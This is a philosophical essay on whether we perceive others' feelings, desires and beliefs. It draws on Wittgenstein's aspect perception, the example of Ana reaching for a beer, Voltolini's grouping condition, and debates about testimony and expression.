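Noticing an aspect is an event, and it usually doesn't happen when we look at people. But Wittgenstein distinguishes the "dawning" of an aspect from its "continuous seeing", as when someone has only ever seen the duck-rabbit as a rabbit. The philosopher Stephen Mulhall made this the basis of a general account of perception in a 1990 book. In Mulhall's view, dawning matters mainly because it reveals a standing attitude. We see a picture straight away as a picture of something, and a person's behaviour as angry or sad, without first seeing meaningless shapes and working out what they are. This attitude shows in how readily we describe pictures and behaviour in those terms and in how we treat them. If Mulhall is right, seeing that someone is sad is a case of continuous aspect perception and doesn't need a moment of discovery.

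In *Seeing Souls*, Techio reports one of Mulhall's arguments for this view. When we switch from seeing the drawing as a rabbit to seeing it as a duck, we talk as if everything had changed, although we know that nothing has. Mulhall thinks this is because we treat pictures so thoroughly as the things they depict that a picture of a duck seems as different from a picture of a rabbit as a duck is from a rabbit. Someone who merely knew what the drawing stood for would have no reason to be so surprised.

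Techio also argues that we must ordinarily be seeing human beings as human all the time, since they can stop looking human to us in unusual conditions. He draws on Wittgenstein, who asks us to imagine that everyone around us is an automaton, behaving as usual but without consciousness. You can just about do this alone in a room. But if you tell yourself in the street that the children over there are mere automata, either the words become meaningless or you get an uncanny feeling. Wittgenstein compares seeing people this way to seeing the crosspieces of a window as a swastika. Techio connects his conclusion with Wittgenstein's remark that his attitude to a friend is "an attitude towards a soul" and not an opinion that the friend has one.

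Baz thinks that Mulhall has built a theory on a phrase that Wittgenstein uses only once in this part of the book. Someone who has only ever seen a rabbit in the drawing says "It's a rabbit", as he might say that there is a red circle over there, and not "I'm seeing it as a rabbit". Only someone else, who knows that the drawing can also be seen as a duck, can say that he is seeing it *as* a rabbit. Wittgenstein also says that nobody takes the knife and fork at a meal *for* cutlery. A ready answer isn't a sign of aspect perception either. If a friend rings and asks where you are, you can say without hesitating that you are at your computer, even if you aren't looking at it.

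According to Baz, the aspects that interest Wittgenstein strike us and then fade, because they go beyond the usual way of taking a thing. Treating continuous seeing as a longer version of this is like treating a lifelong marriage as a long episode of falling in love. In his later book, Baz adds that we perceive an aspect only while we attend to the object in a particular way, and attention soon shifts.

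Baz has the stronger argument about the text, but it's less clear that aspects must fade. The Dalmatian doesn't fade, and it would be odd to say that it was an aspect for the first minute and then merely something we know about. Scotto doesn't accept that all seeing is aspect perception, but she allows for cases like this, pointing out that habit and upbringing can make one way of seeing a thing last. Much of the dispute is therefore about how widely to use the word "aspect".

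Techio's argument about automata is about more than a word, but it doesn't work. Being able to bring about a new aspect doesn't show that we saw the thing under a different aspect before. Before you noticed the likeness between the cousins, you just saw two faces, without seeing them as unlike. Similarly, someone who briefly manages to see the children as automata may previously have seen children without seeing them *as* anything. Even if the argument worked, it would show only that we see people as living, feeling beings, not that we can see that one of them is sad, still less what in particular she wants.

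### Seeing a face as sad

Seeing an expression has some of the marks of aspect perception. A woman in a photograph may at first just look tired to you, and then you notice that she looks sad, although the photograph hasn't changed. You could ask a friend to look for the sadness, and you might help by covering the woman's mouth so that he attends to her eyes. Dinishak gives the example of a stranger whose smile shows a joyful sort of sadness. One person sees this and another doesn't, and the first may have nothing decisive to point to, though the right hint might help the other see it.

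With a live face, by contrast, we usually see that someone has become sad because their face has changed, so there is no puzzle about how it can look different. In many cases, seeing the expression doesn't depend on the will either. If the woman is sobbing, nobody has to try to see her as sad, just as, in Wittgenstein's example, nobody can try to see an ordinary picture of a lion as a lion.

It is also uncertain how far recognising an expression depends on concepts. Dain says that an infant can hear the anger in an adult's voice before it has learned to call it anger, and that a dog can hear it in its owner's. This suggests that some expressions are more like the black and white crosses than the rabbit. However, a child may be frightened by an angry voice without recognising it as angry. Recognising subtler expressions plainly takes experience. Sorgiovanni (2020), in *Wittgenstein on the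 Constitutive Uncertainty of the Mental*, compares learning to do so with the training of an art critic. At first the critic may rely on rules of thumb about brushwork, but after studying hundreds of paintings she can often tell who painted one just by looking. Someone with enough experience of people may similarly develop an "eye" for a sincere apology. Sorgiovanni thinks seeing behaviour as expressive in this way has instructive links with aspect perception.

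The evidence for the relation to other things is stronger. Wittgenstein observes that when a drawing of a smiling face is upside down, you may be able to see that it is smiling but not what kind of smile it is, though every line is still there. He also points out that we can hear sadness as well as see it, whereas we can only see red. If sadness were simply a visible property of a face, like its colour, it would be strange to hear it in a voice too.

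Aspect perception fits least well where seeing an expression can be mistaken. Suppose you see the woman at the window as sad, then learn that she was an actress and wasn't sad at all. You can still say that she looks sad, just as the nephew's chin still looks like his grandfather's, but you were wrong if you thought you had seen that she *was* sad. Wittgenstein similarly says that "sad", applied to a face made of a few lines in a circle, describes how the lines go together, but has a different, though related, meaning when applied to a human being. Aspect perception explains well how a face can look sad, but the look doesn't settle whether the person is sad.

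Dinishak suggests that truth isn't the only standard for judging how we see an expression. When you are apologising to a friend, it may be better to see her smile as generous than as sceptical, because this helps the friendship, whether or not she feels generous. Even if this is good advice about friendship, seeing her smile as generous would be a poor way to find out whether she has forgiven you.

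The puzzle picture is therefore a better model for seeing sadness than the duck-rabbit, because there is something to get right, and a person who doesn't see it is missing something. The comparison is still imperfect, because a face can have every visible sign of sadness when the person is cheerful. Once you have found the Dalmatian in the puzzle picture, you can check by tracing its legs and head, and further checking won't reveal that the picture only appeared to show a dog.

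Baz denies that ordinary sadness is an aspect, for almost the opposite reason. He thinks calling it one makes the link between feelings and behaviour too loose. Pain, he argues, isn't an aspect of groaning, because someone who didn't know that a groaning man was in pain wouldn't know what groaning was. He does allow that the slyness or despair in a smile can strike us, since this goes beyond what we would ordinarily make of it. This seems right about smiles but doubtful about groans. We may well need the concept of pain to understand what a groan is, but people also groan at puns, so knowing what groans are doesn't tell us whether a particular groan expresses pain.

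### Wittgenstein on the word and the process

Even if noticing the despair in a smile is aspect perception, Wittgenstein's remarks shouldn't be treated as a theory of how people detect despair. On one reading, mentioned earlier, he is describing how we use the word "see" and makes no claim about the underlying process. The text supports this reading, since he leaves the causes of noticing an aspect to psychologists and says that his own problem is "not a causal but a conceptual one". He imagines a physiologist who discovers that our eyes follow a different path over a figure depending on which aspect we see. Wittgenstein thinks this discovery wouldn't settle whether aspect perception is a kind of seeing. It would only introduce a new, physiological test for what counts as seeing, which may hide the original problem but won't solve it.

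On this reading, we can answer both yes and no to the question of whether we perceive other people's feelings. Sorgiovanni supports the yes by quoting Wittgenstein's remark about another person's fear: "In general I do not surmise fear in him – I see it." The case for no is that people with normal eyesight nearly always agree about colours, but two of them can look at the same expression and disagree about whether it is genuine, with neither able to prove the other wrong.

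Dain, drawing on Wittgenstein, argues against the claim that we infer people's feelings so habitually that we no longer notice doing it. He compares this to adding five and five. An adult who once had to calculate the answer now just gives it, and it would be misleading to say that he still calculates very quickly or without noticing. Dain concludes that an inference that has become automatic in this way is no longer an inference.

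This is a good reply to anyone who thinks we once reasoned from smiles to joy and have since got faster at it. It doesn't answer psychologists who think the brain draws conclusions from facial cues by a process that was never conscious. If the reading is correct, Wittgenstein doesn't disagree with them, but he is little help to their opponents either, because his remark about seeing fear isn't evidence that the process is perceptual.

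### Aspect-blindness

Wittgenstein wondered whether there could be people unable to see something as something, and called this imagined condition *aspect-blindness*. He asked whether it would be like colour-blindness or like lacking absolute pitch. Dinishak distinguishes two versions. One person might be able to see both the duck and the rabbit but never experience the switch between them. Another might never have an aspect dawn on them, so they couldn't go from seeing splotches to seeing a dog, or notice that two faces were alike. Both would lack a kind of experience that other people have, but neither would see anything incorrectly.

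Wittgenstein also says that we might call someone blind to the expression of a face, and asks whether this would mean that their eyesight was defective. Some philosophers have proposed that autistic people are blind in this way, seeing a scowl clearly but not the anger in it. Baz claims in passing that many people on the autistic spectrum can't bring about changes of aspect for themselves.

The evidence for this is weak. Dinishak cites several studies in which autistic people seemed to differ from others in how often ambiguous figures reversed for them. Researchers haven't agreed on what the differences mean. Some of this research compares spontaneous reversals with reversals that happen after a prompt telling the viewer what the alternatives are, but a person who needs a prompt to see the rabbit isn't blind to it. Bilingual children also do better than monolingual children at reversing ambiguous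 figures, and that difference is no reason to think monolingual children can't see when their parents are angry.

The proposal also assumes that seeing an expression is a kind of aspect perception, which is true of some expressions at most. So even if some autistic people couldn't make the duck-rabbit flip, it wouldn't follow that they couldn't see that a person in tears was upset. And if someone does have difficulty recognising expressions, calling it aspect-blindness does little to explain why. They may look at faces less, find them overwhelming, or see the expression but be unsure what to do about it. These difficulties call for different kinds of help.

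Autistic people also notice aspects that others miss. Dinishak's example is Temple Grandin, an autistic woman who designed more humane slaughterhouses by working out how they would look to a cow. She could see a short chain hanging from a fence as frightening, though the people who worked there had presumably walked past it every day.

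## Can aspect perception show what, in particular, a person believes or wants?

A face can look sad, but it's less obvious that anything could look like wanting a beer. The aspect account has one advantage here, because an aspect can involve a person's surroundings as well as the person, and the surroundings often include the thing they want.

### Ana's hand between two bottles

Suppose the onlooker comes into the kitchen and finds Ana bending down at the open fridge, shifting jars about. She might be tidying. Then he notices a bottle of beer behind the milk, and he sees her as reaching for it. She is clearing the jars out of her way, tilting her head to see past the milk and stretching her fingers towards the neck of the bottle. She is moving as before, but he sees her movements differently, just as someone who has found the Dalmatian sees the splotches differently. Shifting the jars now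 looks like part of the reach, while her humming does not. Dinishak quotes a remark by Wittgenstein that fits this case well: "it is as if one had brought a concept to what one sees".

The aspect account can also answer a difficulty with Siegel's method, which requires two experiences of the same reach that differ only in what Ana seems to want. If a bottle of ginger ale stands next to the beer and her hand is heading for the gap between them, an onlooker may see the hand as going for the beer or for the ginger ale, and perhaps switch between the two, while both bottles look the same. If people do experience such a switch, it concerns what Ana wants.

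An aspect may even include something we need a "that" clause to state. Morton, in *From Tracking Relations to Propositional Attitudes*, imagines a man called Toby who is afraid of spiders. Toby is sitting near a small spider on the floor. He glances at it nervously, hastily puts on his hat and holds the hat down with his hands. This will baffle anyone who hasn't noticed the spider, but anyone who has can see that Toby is afraid of it and afraid that it will land on his head.

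On this account, we see what someone wants or fears when the attitude and its object organise what we see of the person. The account doesn't depend on whether Ana's reaching is part of her desire or only an effect of it, so it avoids the hardest question facing the constitution view.

### Right and wrong ways of seeing a reach

However, seeing something in a certain way doesn't make it so. If Ana is fetching the beer for her brother, the onlooker can still see her as wanting a drink, and just as vividly. We can learn what people want through aspect perception only if there is a difference between seeing a reach correctly and incorrectly.

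There is no such difference with the duck-rabbit. Agam-Segal (2012), in *Reflecting on Language from “Sideways-on”*, suggests that there may be no question of which concept is right for it. On this view, seeing an aspect means applying a concept without committing yourself to it. If you suddenly see your father in your own reflection, you aren't committed to identifying yourself with him. But a doctor who recognises the symptoms of malaria judges that the patient has malaria. An onlooker who says that Ana wants a beer and goes to find the bottle opener has committed himself, as the doctor has.

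Baz contrasts aspects with what is objectively there to be seen, and quotes Wittgenstein's remark that they "teach us nothing about the external world". On his view, several people can see the same aspect, but it doesn't exist independently of being perceived. Ana's desire does, since she wanted the beer before anyone came into the kitchen. Baz also observes that we describe ordinary objects to people who can't see them, whereas we normally mention an aspect to someone who is looking at the same thing. Ana's desire is like an ordinary object in this respect, because the onlooker can inform a friend in the next room that she wants a beer.

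So Ana's desire isn't itself an aspect in Wittgenstein's sense, but aspects might still help us find out about desires. The puzzle picture really is a picture of a dog, and people discover this by seeing the splotches as one. A defender of the aspect account can say that the onlooker similarly sees the reach correctly if Ana wants to drink the beer and incorrectly if she doesn't. This is a good standard, but the onlooker can't tell from the look of the reach whether he is seeing it correctly. Unlike someone looking at the puzzle picture, who has the whole dog in front of them, he doesn't have in front of him everything that would make it true that Ana wants a drink.

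Agam-Segal gives aspect perception a more modest role that suits this case better. Seeing an aspect can be "preparatory", giving us a reason to apply the concept in earnest. For example, seeing a likeness between two faces may justify using a picture of one to identify the other. Seeing Ana's reach as a thirsty person's reach could likewise be a reason to judge that she is thirsty. But the strength of this reason depends on how often people who look like that are thirsty, which the onlooker can't see in the reach.

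He also can't rely on how immediate the impression feels. Spaulding reports an example from a reviewer, who saw a black teenager on a bus as intending to mug him. The reviewer knew about implicit bias and didn't want to be prejudiced, but he couldn't help seeing the teenager that way. The impression had quite specific content, yet it seems to have come from a stereotype and not from anything the teenager was doing.

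### A beer, the last beer or something cold

Suppose Ana does want the bottle for herself. She may want a beer, this bottle because it is the last one, or anything cold. Her reach may be the same in all three cases. The cases differ in what she would do if, for instance, there were a second bottle at the back or a jug of lemonade on the same shelf.

In a similar example from Morton, we hear that Zsofia wants an apple and take her to be hungry, but she may be planning a still life or have a cat that likes fruit. She may want one apple in particular, or any apple may do. She may even want the apple of eternal youth, which does not exist. Morton distinguishes such attitudes from simpler relations between a person and an object, such as watching a spider or looking for a phone. Small children and many animals can recognise that one creature is watching or following another without having the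 concepts of belief and desire.

An aspect that unites a hand and a bottle seems to show a relation of this simpler kind. It shows that Ana is after that bottle, but not that she wants to drink a beer. Ordinary talk makes this difference easy to overlook. Morton points out that when someone says Zsofia wants the apple at the end of the branch, we assume she knows where the apple is, although the speaker hasn't said so. The onlooker may describe Ana's desire more exactly than he saw it for much the same reason.

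Voltolini quotes an imaginary conversation by the philosopher Richard Wollheim about a painting of a landscape with ruins. The viewer agrees that he can see the columns, and can see them as coming from a temple and as thrown down hundreds of years ago by barbarians. Asked whether he can see them as thrown down by barbarians wearing the skins of wild asses, he pauses and says no. A conversation about Ana could go the same way. Can you see her as reaching for the bottle, for the beer, for the last beer, or for the last of the beers that her brother brought back from Ghent? Someone who knows about the trip to Ghent may be tempted to say yes to all of these, which suggests that at some point they are reporting what they know rather than what they see.

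Beliefs can differ even more finely, because what people believe about a thing depends on how they think of it. Psychologists call this the *aspectuality* of belief, where "aspect" refers to the believer's way of thinking, not the onlooker's way of seeing. Cognition and Culture's *Children's grasp of the aspectuality of beliefs* quotes the psychologist Hannes Rakoczy, who holds that nobody understands propositional attitudes without some basic grasp of this feature. Suppose the bottle in Ana's hand is her brother's birthday present. She may believe that the bottle is hers to drink without believing that the present is. The bottle looks the same to an onlooker whichever way Ana is thinking of it.

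A defender might reply that many attitudes are less exact than the sentences we use to report them. Ana may not have settled whether she wants a beer or just something cold, and may find out only when someone offers her lemonade. In that case the onlooker hasn't missed anything. The reply is fair for passing desires, but it doesn't apply to the birthday present, since Ana would be horrified to learn what she had just opened.

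### Beliefs in the background

When Ana opens the fridge to get a beer, her belief that there is beer in it guides what she does. So do her beliefs that the door isn't locked, that the floor will hold her and that the bottle isn't stuck to the shelf. If guiding an action were enough to make a belief visible, an onlooker would see an enormous number of beliefs whenever anyone opened a fridge.

Ana's desire stands out because it makes her separate movements parts of one action. Most of the beliefs behind the action are more like the background of a picture, which viewers need to see the figure but don't see as anything in particular. A belief can therefore influence an action without being expressed in it. Ana's belief that there is beer in the fridge may be an example when she pulls the door open.

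Beliefs become easier to see when they are false. Suppose Ana picks up a milk carton that she thinks is full, but it is almost empty. She braces her arm, lifts, and the carton flies up. For a moment, her belief that it was heavy is almost as easy to see as the carton. In one of Morton's examples, someone looks at an object through a panel that bends the light, so the object seems to be several degrees away from its true position. She points to the wrong place, and would miss in the same direction if she tried to touch the object or shine a light at it. An onlooker might at first see her pointing as careless, and then see it as careful pointing at where she thinks the object is. This is probably the best case for seeing a belief under an aspect.

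True beliefs are harder to see than false ones because the facts usually explain the behaviour as well as the beliefs do. If the beer is behind the milk and Ana reaches behind the milk, an onlooker can understand her movement from where the beer is, without having to think about her beliefs.

There may also be a psychological reason why desires seem easier to see than beliefs, but it may not be the difference between factive and nonfactive states. A person can be in a *factive* state, such as knowing, only if its content is true. deAlwis (2025), in *SSPP 2025*, discusses Evan Westra and Jennifer Nagel's proposal that factive states are easier to attribute than beliefs, because to attribute a belief we have to keep the other person's picture of the world apart from our own. But desires aren't factive either, since Ana wants to be drinking a beer before she is drinking one, and deAlwis argues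 that the proposal makes the wrong predictions about them.

### Attitudes with nothing to show

While Ana is at the fridge, she believes that the corner shop shuts at ten. This belief is detached, since nothing she is doing or saying relates to the shop. People can see splotches as a dog only because there are splotches to see and organise. Ana's behaviour gives an onlooker nothing to organise in this way into a belief about the shop.

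Schwitzgebel's (2012) account of attitudes in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* explains why this is so common. In his view, to have an attitude is mainly to have dispositions that match a stereotype closely enough and in the right respects. A stereotype is the cluster of dispositions that people would regard as characteristic of the attitude. For example, someone who thinks their colleagues are talented will tend to seek their advice, will not be surprised when they win prizes and will feel a loss if they leave. Ana's belief about the shop would similarly consist in being ready to answer "ten" if anyone asks, to hurry if she needs milk at a quarter to, and to be surprised if she finds the shop open at eleven. She can have all these dispositions while she stands at the fridge and shows none of them.

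Schwitzgebel notes that "attitude" used to mean a posture, especially in statues and paintings, and he proposes that we think of attitudes as postures of the mind. Anyone can see a statue's posture at a glance, but a mental posture is a pattern in what someone would do, think and feel in a wide range of circumstances. When the attitude is narrow, such as wanting a plum and not a peach, Schwitzgebel says that most of this pattern is counterfactual, concerning what the person would have done if the fruit bowl had been different.

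He calls his account "superficial" because it says that having an attitude means fitting the pattern, not having some underlying structure such as a sentence stored in the brain. He isn't claiming that attitudes are on view, since the pattern includes private feelings and further thoughts as well as behaviour. The stored-sentence view doesn't make detached attitudes any easier to see, because a sentence that Ana isn't using won't affect how she looks.

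The account also suggests that we never see the whole of an expressive attitude. Schwitzgebel compares attitudes to personality traits. Someone who sees a woman chatting happily at a party sees one of the things extraverts do, but she may be making a special effort for the host. Similarly, Ana's reach is one of the many things a person who wants a beer is disposed to do. Stout's example of feeling someone's strength in their grip shows that a single episode can reveal a disposition very well. But people show strength in much the same way each time, while a belief can lead to different behaviour depending on what else the person thinks and wants.

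Attitudes can be detached for different reasons. Schwitzgebel allows that someone may have a disposition without showing it if something gets in the way, such as sleep or a foul mood. Ana's phone call got in the way of her showing that she wanted a beer, though an observant friend might have noticed her glancing at the kitchen and seen some significance in it. Her belief about the shop has no bearing on what she is doing, so she gives no such sign of it, even though nothing is getting in the way.

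Occasionally someone expresses a belief by doing nothing. If Ana needs milk for the morning and keeps chatting at five to ten, a friend may see her as thinking the shop is open late. But she would look the same if she had forgotten the milk.

### Voltolini's grouping condition

Even where an aspect organises a scene, we can ask whether we perceive what it reveals. In 2026 Voltolini proposed a criterion for *higher-level properties*, which depend on simpler ones such as colour and shape. We can perceive such a property, on this criterion, if and only if we grasp it both immediately and through *grouping*. For Voltolini, grasping it immediately includes grasping it quickly, involuntarily and without even an unconscious inference. In grouping, attention organises the elements of a scene into a whole. One of Voltolini's examples is a grid of squares in which people can see either a cross or a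 diamond. Nobody could see either shape by attending to just two neighbouring squares.

The grouping condition matters because we grasp many things immediately that we don't perceive. A passenger on a train can't help understanding a boring conversation nearby. Voltolini denies that she perceives what the words mean, because their meanings depend on conventions and no way of grouping the sounds reveals them. For example, someone may hear "Dionysus is Greek" twice, with the same grammatical structure and even the same mental image, and take it to be about Dionysus the Elder the first time and his son the second.

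Voltolini lists intentions among the properties that other philosophers have thought perceivable, but doesn't test intentions, desires or beliefs against the criterion. When Ana reaches for the beer, her hand, her gaze, the displaced jars and the bottle form a group, which the onlooker couldn't grasp by attending to her hand alone. But Voltolini's treatment of causation suggests that perceiving this group isn't enough for perceiving her desire. A ball can look as if it is pushing a shadow, although balls don't push shadows. Voltolini concludes that we perceive a "pushing-like organization", which a scene can have whether or not one thing is really pushing another. By the same reasoning, the onlooker perceives a wanting-like organisation, which Ana's reach would have even if she were fetching the beer for her brother.

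Voltolini's argument about trees supports the same conclusion. In his example, a planet has forests that look exactly like ours but contain a different species in place of pines. A woman learns to pick out these trees by sight and is then transported to a forest on Earth, where the pines look to her just as the other trees did. Voltolini argues that she has therefore learned to see a "pineish" look that both species share, not the property of belonging to either. Ana could likewise be swapped, between one glance and the next, for a twin who moves in exactly the same way but is getting the beer for someone else. The onlooker would notice no difference, so it seems that he was only ever seeing a look that the two women share.

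The argument is weaker for people than for trees. A defender of direct perception could say that the onlooker sees the twin as wanting a drink, and that this is an illusion. Voltolini considers a similar reply about the trees and answers that the woman isn't deluded in either forest. That answer is plausible for trees, but people often do give a false impression of what they want. The criterion therefore leaves some room for perceiving desires, if we count such impressions as illusions and not as mistaken judgements.

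Ana's belief that there is beer in the closed fridge is much less likely to meet the grouping condition. The onlooker can group only Ana, her arm and the door, and these form the same group whether she believes there is beer inside or only hopes there is. He may think of her belief immediately and without effort, but he then grasps it without perceiving it, as the passenger grasps what the people in the next seats are saying. The belief that the carton was full is more likely to meet the condition, because the braced arm and the flying carton do form a distinctive group.

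Voltolini presents the general criterion as a conjecture that new examples might overturn, so these results are provisional too.

### What context and time can add

Defenders of the aspect account can reply that the difficulties come from considering too little of the scene. If the onlooker can see a single glass on the table and the brother asleep on the sofa, he has good reason to see Ana as getting a beer for herself. Spaulding reports the philosopher Dan Zahavi's argument that relying on context in this way needn't involve inference, since we rely on context even when we see ordinary objects.

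Spaulding's *On Whether We Can See Intentions* describes an experiment that bears on this reply. Volunteers watched three-second films of a hand grasping a cup, either against an empty background or among a teapot, a plate and some biscuits. The researchers measured the response of mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when we do something and when we watch someone else do it. The response was stronger when the tea things were there, but the tea things alone produced no such response. Telling volunteers to pay attention to the intention made no difference. The researchers concluded that the cells register the purpose of the grasp. Spaulding thinks the cells only anticipate the next movement. On either interpretation, the surroundings affect how the brain responds to a grasp, but the experiment doesn't show that they affect how the grasp looks.

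The reply works only for context that the onlooker can see. In one of Spaulding's examples, a woman rummages in her handbag just after a waiter has given her the bill. Spaulding thinks we infer that she is looking for her wallet, but a defender could say that we see the bill and the rummaging as belonging together. In another example, Spaulding reaches for her phone on her father's birthday. If you conclude that she is about to ring him, you do so mostly because you know what day it is and that she reliably rings her family on their birthdays. The date isn't part of the scene in the way the bill is.

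Defenders can also point out that perception takes time. Voltolini accepts that we perceive a melody as a whole even though it takes time to hear. Similarly, if the onlooker keeps watching while Ana opens the bottle, pours the beer and drinks it with a sigh, he can see a pattern that rules out the possibility that the beer was for the thirsty brother. But when he first said that she wanted a beer, he had seen only the start of that pattern, and many patterns start in the same way. By the time he has seen the whole pattern, Ana has drunk the beer and may no longer want one.

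A detached attitude can also become expressive over time. At ten to ten Ana looks at the clock, grabs her coat, runs to the shop on the corner and slumps when she sees the shutters down. Anyone following her could see her as hurrying to get there before it shut. But they couldn't see that she thought it shut at ten, since she would have run in the same way if she had thought it shut at five to ten.

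### From a bottle in view to an unexpressed belief

The help that aspect perception can give declines by degrees:

1. Ana reaches for a bottle that the onlooker can see. Seeing her movement as a reach for that bottle gives him the object of her desire, though he may be wrong about whether the drink is for her.
2. Toby holds his hat on and watches the spider. The spider and his head are both in view, and his movements make little sense except as protection against a spider landing on him. An aspect can supply nearly the whole content of his fear.
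3. Ana wants to drink the beer and not to serve it. An aspect can supply this if a lone glass or her next few movements are part of what the onlooker sees. If not, he has to rely on what he knows about her.
4. Ana wants the bottle because it is the last one, or because it is cold. An aspect can supply only what these desires have in common, which is that she is after the bottle.
5. Ana lifts an almost empty carton that she believes to be full. Her mistake gives the belief a look of its own, and an aspect can briefly supply its content.
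6. Ana opens the fridge, believing correctly that there is beer inside. The onlooker can see her as looking for something, but an aspect won't tell him that she believes the beer is there and isn't just hoping.
7. Ana wants a beer while she is on the phone and gives almost no sign of it. An aspect might make something of a glance at the kitchen, but it could easily owe more to the onlooker's expectations than to Ana.
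8. Ana believes that the corner shop shuts at ten, and nothing she is doing depends on it. Aspect perception supplies nothing, and until she acts on the belief or mentions it, the onlooker can know about it only in some other way.

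## When someone speaks, do we perceive what they believe?

Nothing Ana did at the fridge showed that she believed the corner shop shuts at ten. Then her brother wondered aloud whether there was still time to buy milk, and she said, "The shop shuts at ten." Speech is the only kind of behaviour that can state the content of a belief in full. If her brother can perceive her belief in her words, most of the difficulty about perceiving the contents of beliefs disappears.

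The idea that we can perceive a speaker's beliefs relies on a sincere assertion expressing a belief in the same way that a smile expresses pleasure. Philosophers of language have their own version of the claim about assertions. Green (2010), in *How do speech acts express psychological states?*, quotes John Searle's 1969 proposal that a speech act counts as expressing the state named in its sincerity condition. This is the state a speaker must be in for the act to be sincere, such as regret for an apology or belief for an assertion. But "counts as" suggests a convention, and a convention could make a sentence count as expressing a belief that the speaker doesn't have. Smiles don't seem to need a convention, so the comparison with smiles needs some defence.

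### Meaning, vouching and believing

Ana's brother may learn three things from her remark: what the words mean, that she vouches for them, and that she believes them. *Expression, testimony, and other minds* (Parrott, 2025) gives an example of words that the speaker may or may not vouch for. Parrott's neighbour Sue says, "I feel frustrated with the Council." The words mean the same whether she is telling him how she feels, joking, rehearsing for a performance or quoting someone else, but she vouches for them only if she is telling him something. Vouching doesn't guarantee belief either, since a liar vouches for something she doesn't believe. People can also reveal an attitude without vouching for anything, as when someone insinuates that she is annoyed by a colleague's work habits.

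Even the first of the three may not be a matter of perception, since Voltolini denies that we perceive what words mean. If he is right, Ana's brother can't perceive the content of her belief, because he gets it entirely from the meaning of her words. Others can reject Voltolini's view if they think that words sound different once we understand them and that we hear their meaning. But they would still have to explain how Ana's brother gets from the meaning of her words to her belief.

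### Updike on the American dream

Richardson, in *Learning Belief from Assertion*, argues that we can learn what a speaker believes without inference. Suppose the radio host Eleanor Wachtel asks the novelist John Updike whether he thinks the American dream is still alive, and he says that it is. He is reporting on the American dream, not on himself, and in doing so he expresses his belief that it is alive. If we heard his answer as a report on his own mind, we would be treating him like a man describing a room that only he can see into, and he would be telling Wachtel nothing about the American dream.

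Richardson follows Charles Taylor and John McDowell, who hold that we can experience behaviour as expressing a state of mind. If Wachtel hears Updike's answer as expressing his belief, she doesn't need a generalisation about what people who say such things usually believe. She also learns that he stands behind the belief. An assertion shows the speaker's own commitment, whereas someone holding their head shows a pain that they merely have. Richardson thinks such commitment is part of what belief is. When we ask people whether they believe the dog is asleep, we want their verdict on the dog, not the result of a search through their minds. A man who says he can't shake the "belief" that his father hates him, though he actually thinks otherwise, is describing a fixation rather than a belief.

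This explains well how Ana can tell us what she thinks without mentioning her thoughts. The argument against inference is weaker. Richardson assumes that if Wachtel had to infer the belief, she couldn't have experienced Updike's answer as something he was doing. But she could hear that he was asserting something, which is an action, and then infer that he believed it. Richardson grants that knowing someone has asserted something isn't yet knowing that they believe it. Hearing the assertion *as* the expression of a belief is supposed to close this gap, but the dispute is about whether people can do that without inference. Richardson also uses "learn" in a sense that allows people to learn things that aren't true, so immediately learning what someone believes needn't amount to knowing it.

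### Taking Ana's word for what she wants

Ana can also talk about her own mind. If she says "I want a beer", she is telling us about her desire, and we can take her word for it. Gomes, in *Testimony and Other Minds*, points out that philosophers have mostly ignored this possibility, although it is hard to see how else we would know much of what people hope for or imagine. Gomes argues that testimony can be a *basic* source of knowledge about other minds, meaning that it doesn't depend on knowledge of them that we get in some other way.

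The standard objection is that we can't take someone's word for anything unless we already know that they have a mind. H. H. Price argued in 1938 that communication is by definition a relation between minds, so nobody can use it as evidence of other minds. Gomes accepts that we must know that a speaker has a mind, but denies that we must know it independently of what she tells us. He compares this to seeing a pig in the garden. Perhaps you can't know by sight that the pig is there without also knowing that you are perceiving, but seeing the pig can give you both pieces of knowledge. Similarly, if Priya says that she is tired, you can learn from this both that she is tired and that she has a mind.

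Paul Faulkner objects that testimony is too unlike perception for this to work. Hearing about the weather in Manchester doesn't reveal the weather as seeing it would, and anyone who doubts the report can go and look. Gomes replies that testimony about one's own mind is different. When someone says that she is thinking about Manchester, her words do seem to reveal the thought, and often we have no other way to find out. We do often lack another way, but this shows how much we need testimony, not what it rests on. Gomes's view also requires Ana to have some other way of knowing her own mind, since she can pass on only what she knows. If she is sincere but wrong about what she wants, taking her word for it will mislead us.

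Parrott argues that testimony about minds rests on something more fundamental. The argument can be put in six steps:

1. To tell someone something is to assure them that it is true. This is the assurance view of testimony, which Richard Moran has done most to develop.
2. The speaker's words give this assurance only if the hearer recognises that she intends to inform them.
3. So anyone who learns from Ana's testimony that she wants a beer must already know something about her mind, namely that she intends to inform them.
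4. They don't learn about this intention from testimony, since people rarely announce that they intend to inform us. (If Ana did announce it, her hearer would have to recognise the intention behind the announcement.)
5. They know about it because she expresses it in the way she speaks.
6. Knowledge of minds through testimony therefore depends on knowledge of minds through expressive behaviour.

"Already" in the third step refers to what supports what, not to timing, so Ana's brother may grasp her intention and her message at the same moment and from the same words.

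The argument depends mostly on its first two steps. Parrott concedes that Gomes would be right if testimony worked like perception, but argues that it doesn't. You can learn that an apple is red by looking at it, even if you have no view about whether your experience is a case of seeing. But if you have no view about whether Sue is joking, her sentence gives you no reason to think she is frustrated. This seems right, and it makes the argument fairly convincing. However, the argument concludes only that Ana's brother has to know from her expressive behaviour that she means to tell him something. He may still have only her word for it that she wants a beer.

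### Pigs, coriander and curtains

If expressive behaviour is the more fundamental source, we need to know how people learn from it. Gomes and Parrott both think philosophers have been too quick to assume that people must do so either by perception or by inference from evidence.

J. L. Austin pointed out that buckets of pig food and marks on the ground are evidence of a pig, but seeing the pig settles the question. For Gomes, the important difference is that someone can have evidence for a thing and still be wrong about it. Expressions, as we ordinarily talk about them, rule out this kind of error. If Rahul is expressing his anger, he is angry. A twitching eyebrow may be only evidence that he is holding his anger in, but an outburst expresses it.

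Recognising an expression also differs somewhat from seeing the pig. Gomes contrasts recognising coriander by its look with working out that Sadiq is in his office from his drawn curtains, which are always drawn when he works. In the second case you recognise the curtains, not Sadiq. Gomes thinks we know about anger in a similar way, by recognising an expression of anger that is distinct from the anger itself. Our knowledge of minds would then not be based on evidence, and it would not be perceptual in any straightforward sense.

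Parrott also explains why expressions guarantee the states they express. He proposes that part of what makes something an expression of frustration is that it happens while the person is frustrated. Someone who knows that Sue is expressing frustration can therefore conclude that she is frustrated without relying on probabilities, just as someone who knows that the coffee shop sells donuts on Thursdays and that today is Thursday can conclude that it sells donuts today. Parrott is happy to call this knowledge "inferential" in a broad sense, and he regards his difference from Gomes on this point as one of terminology.

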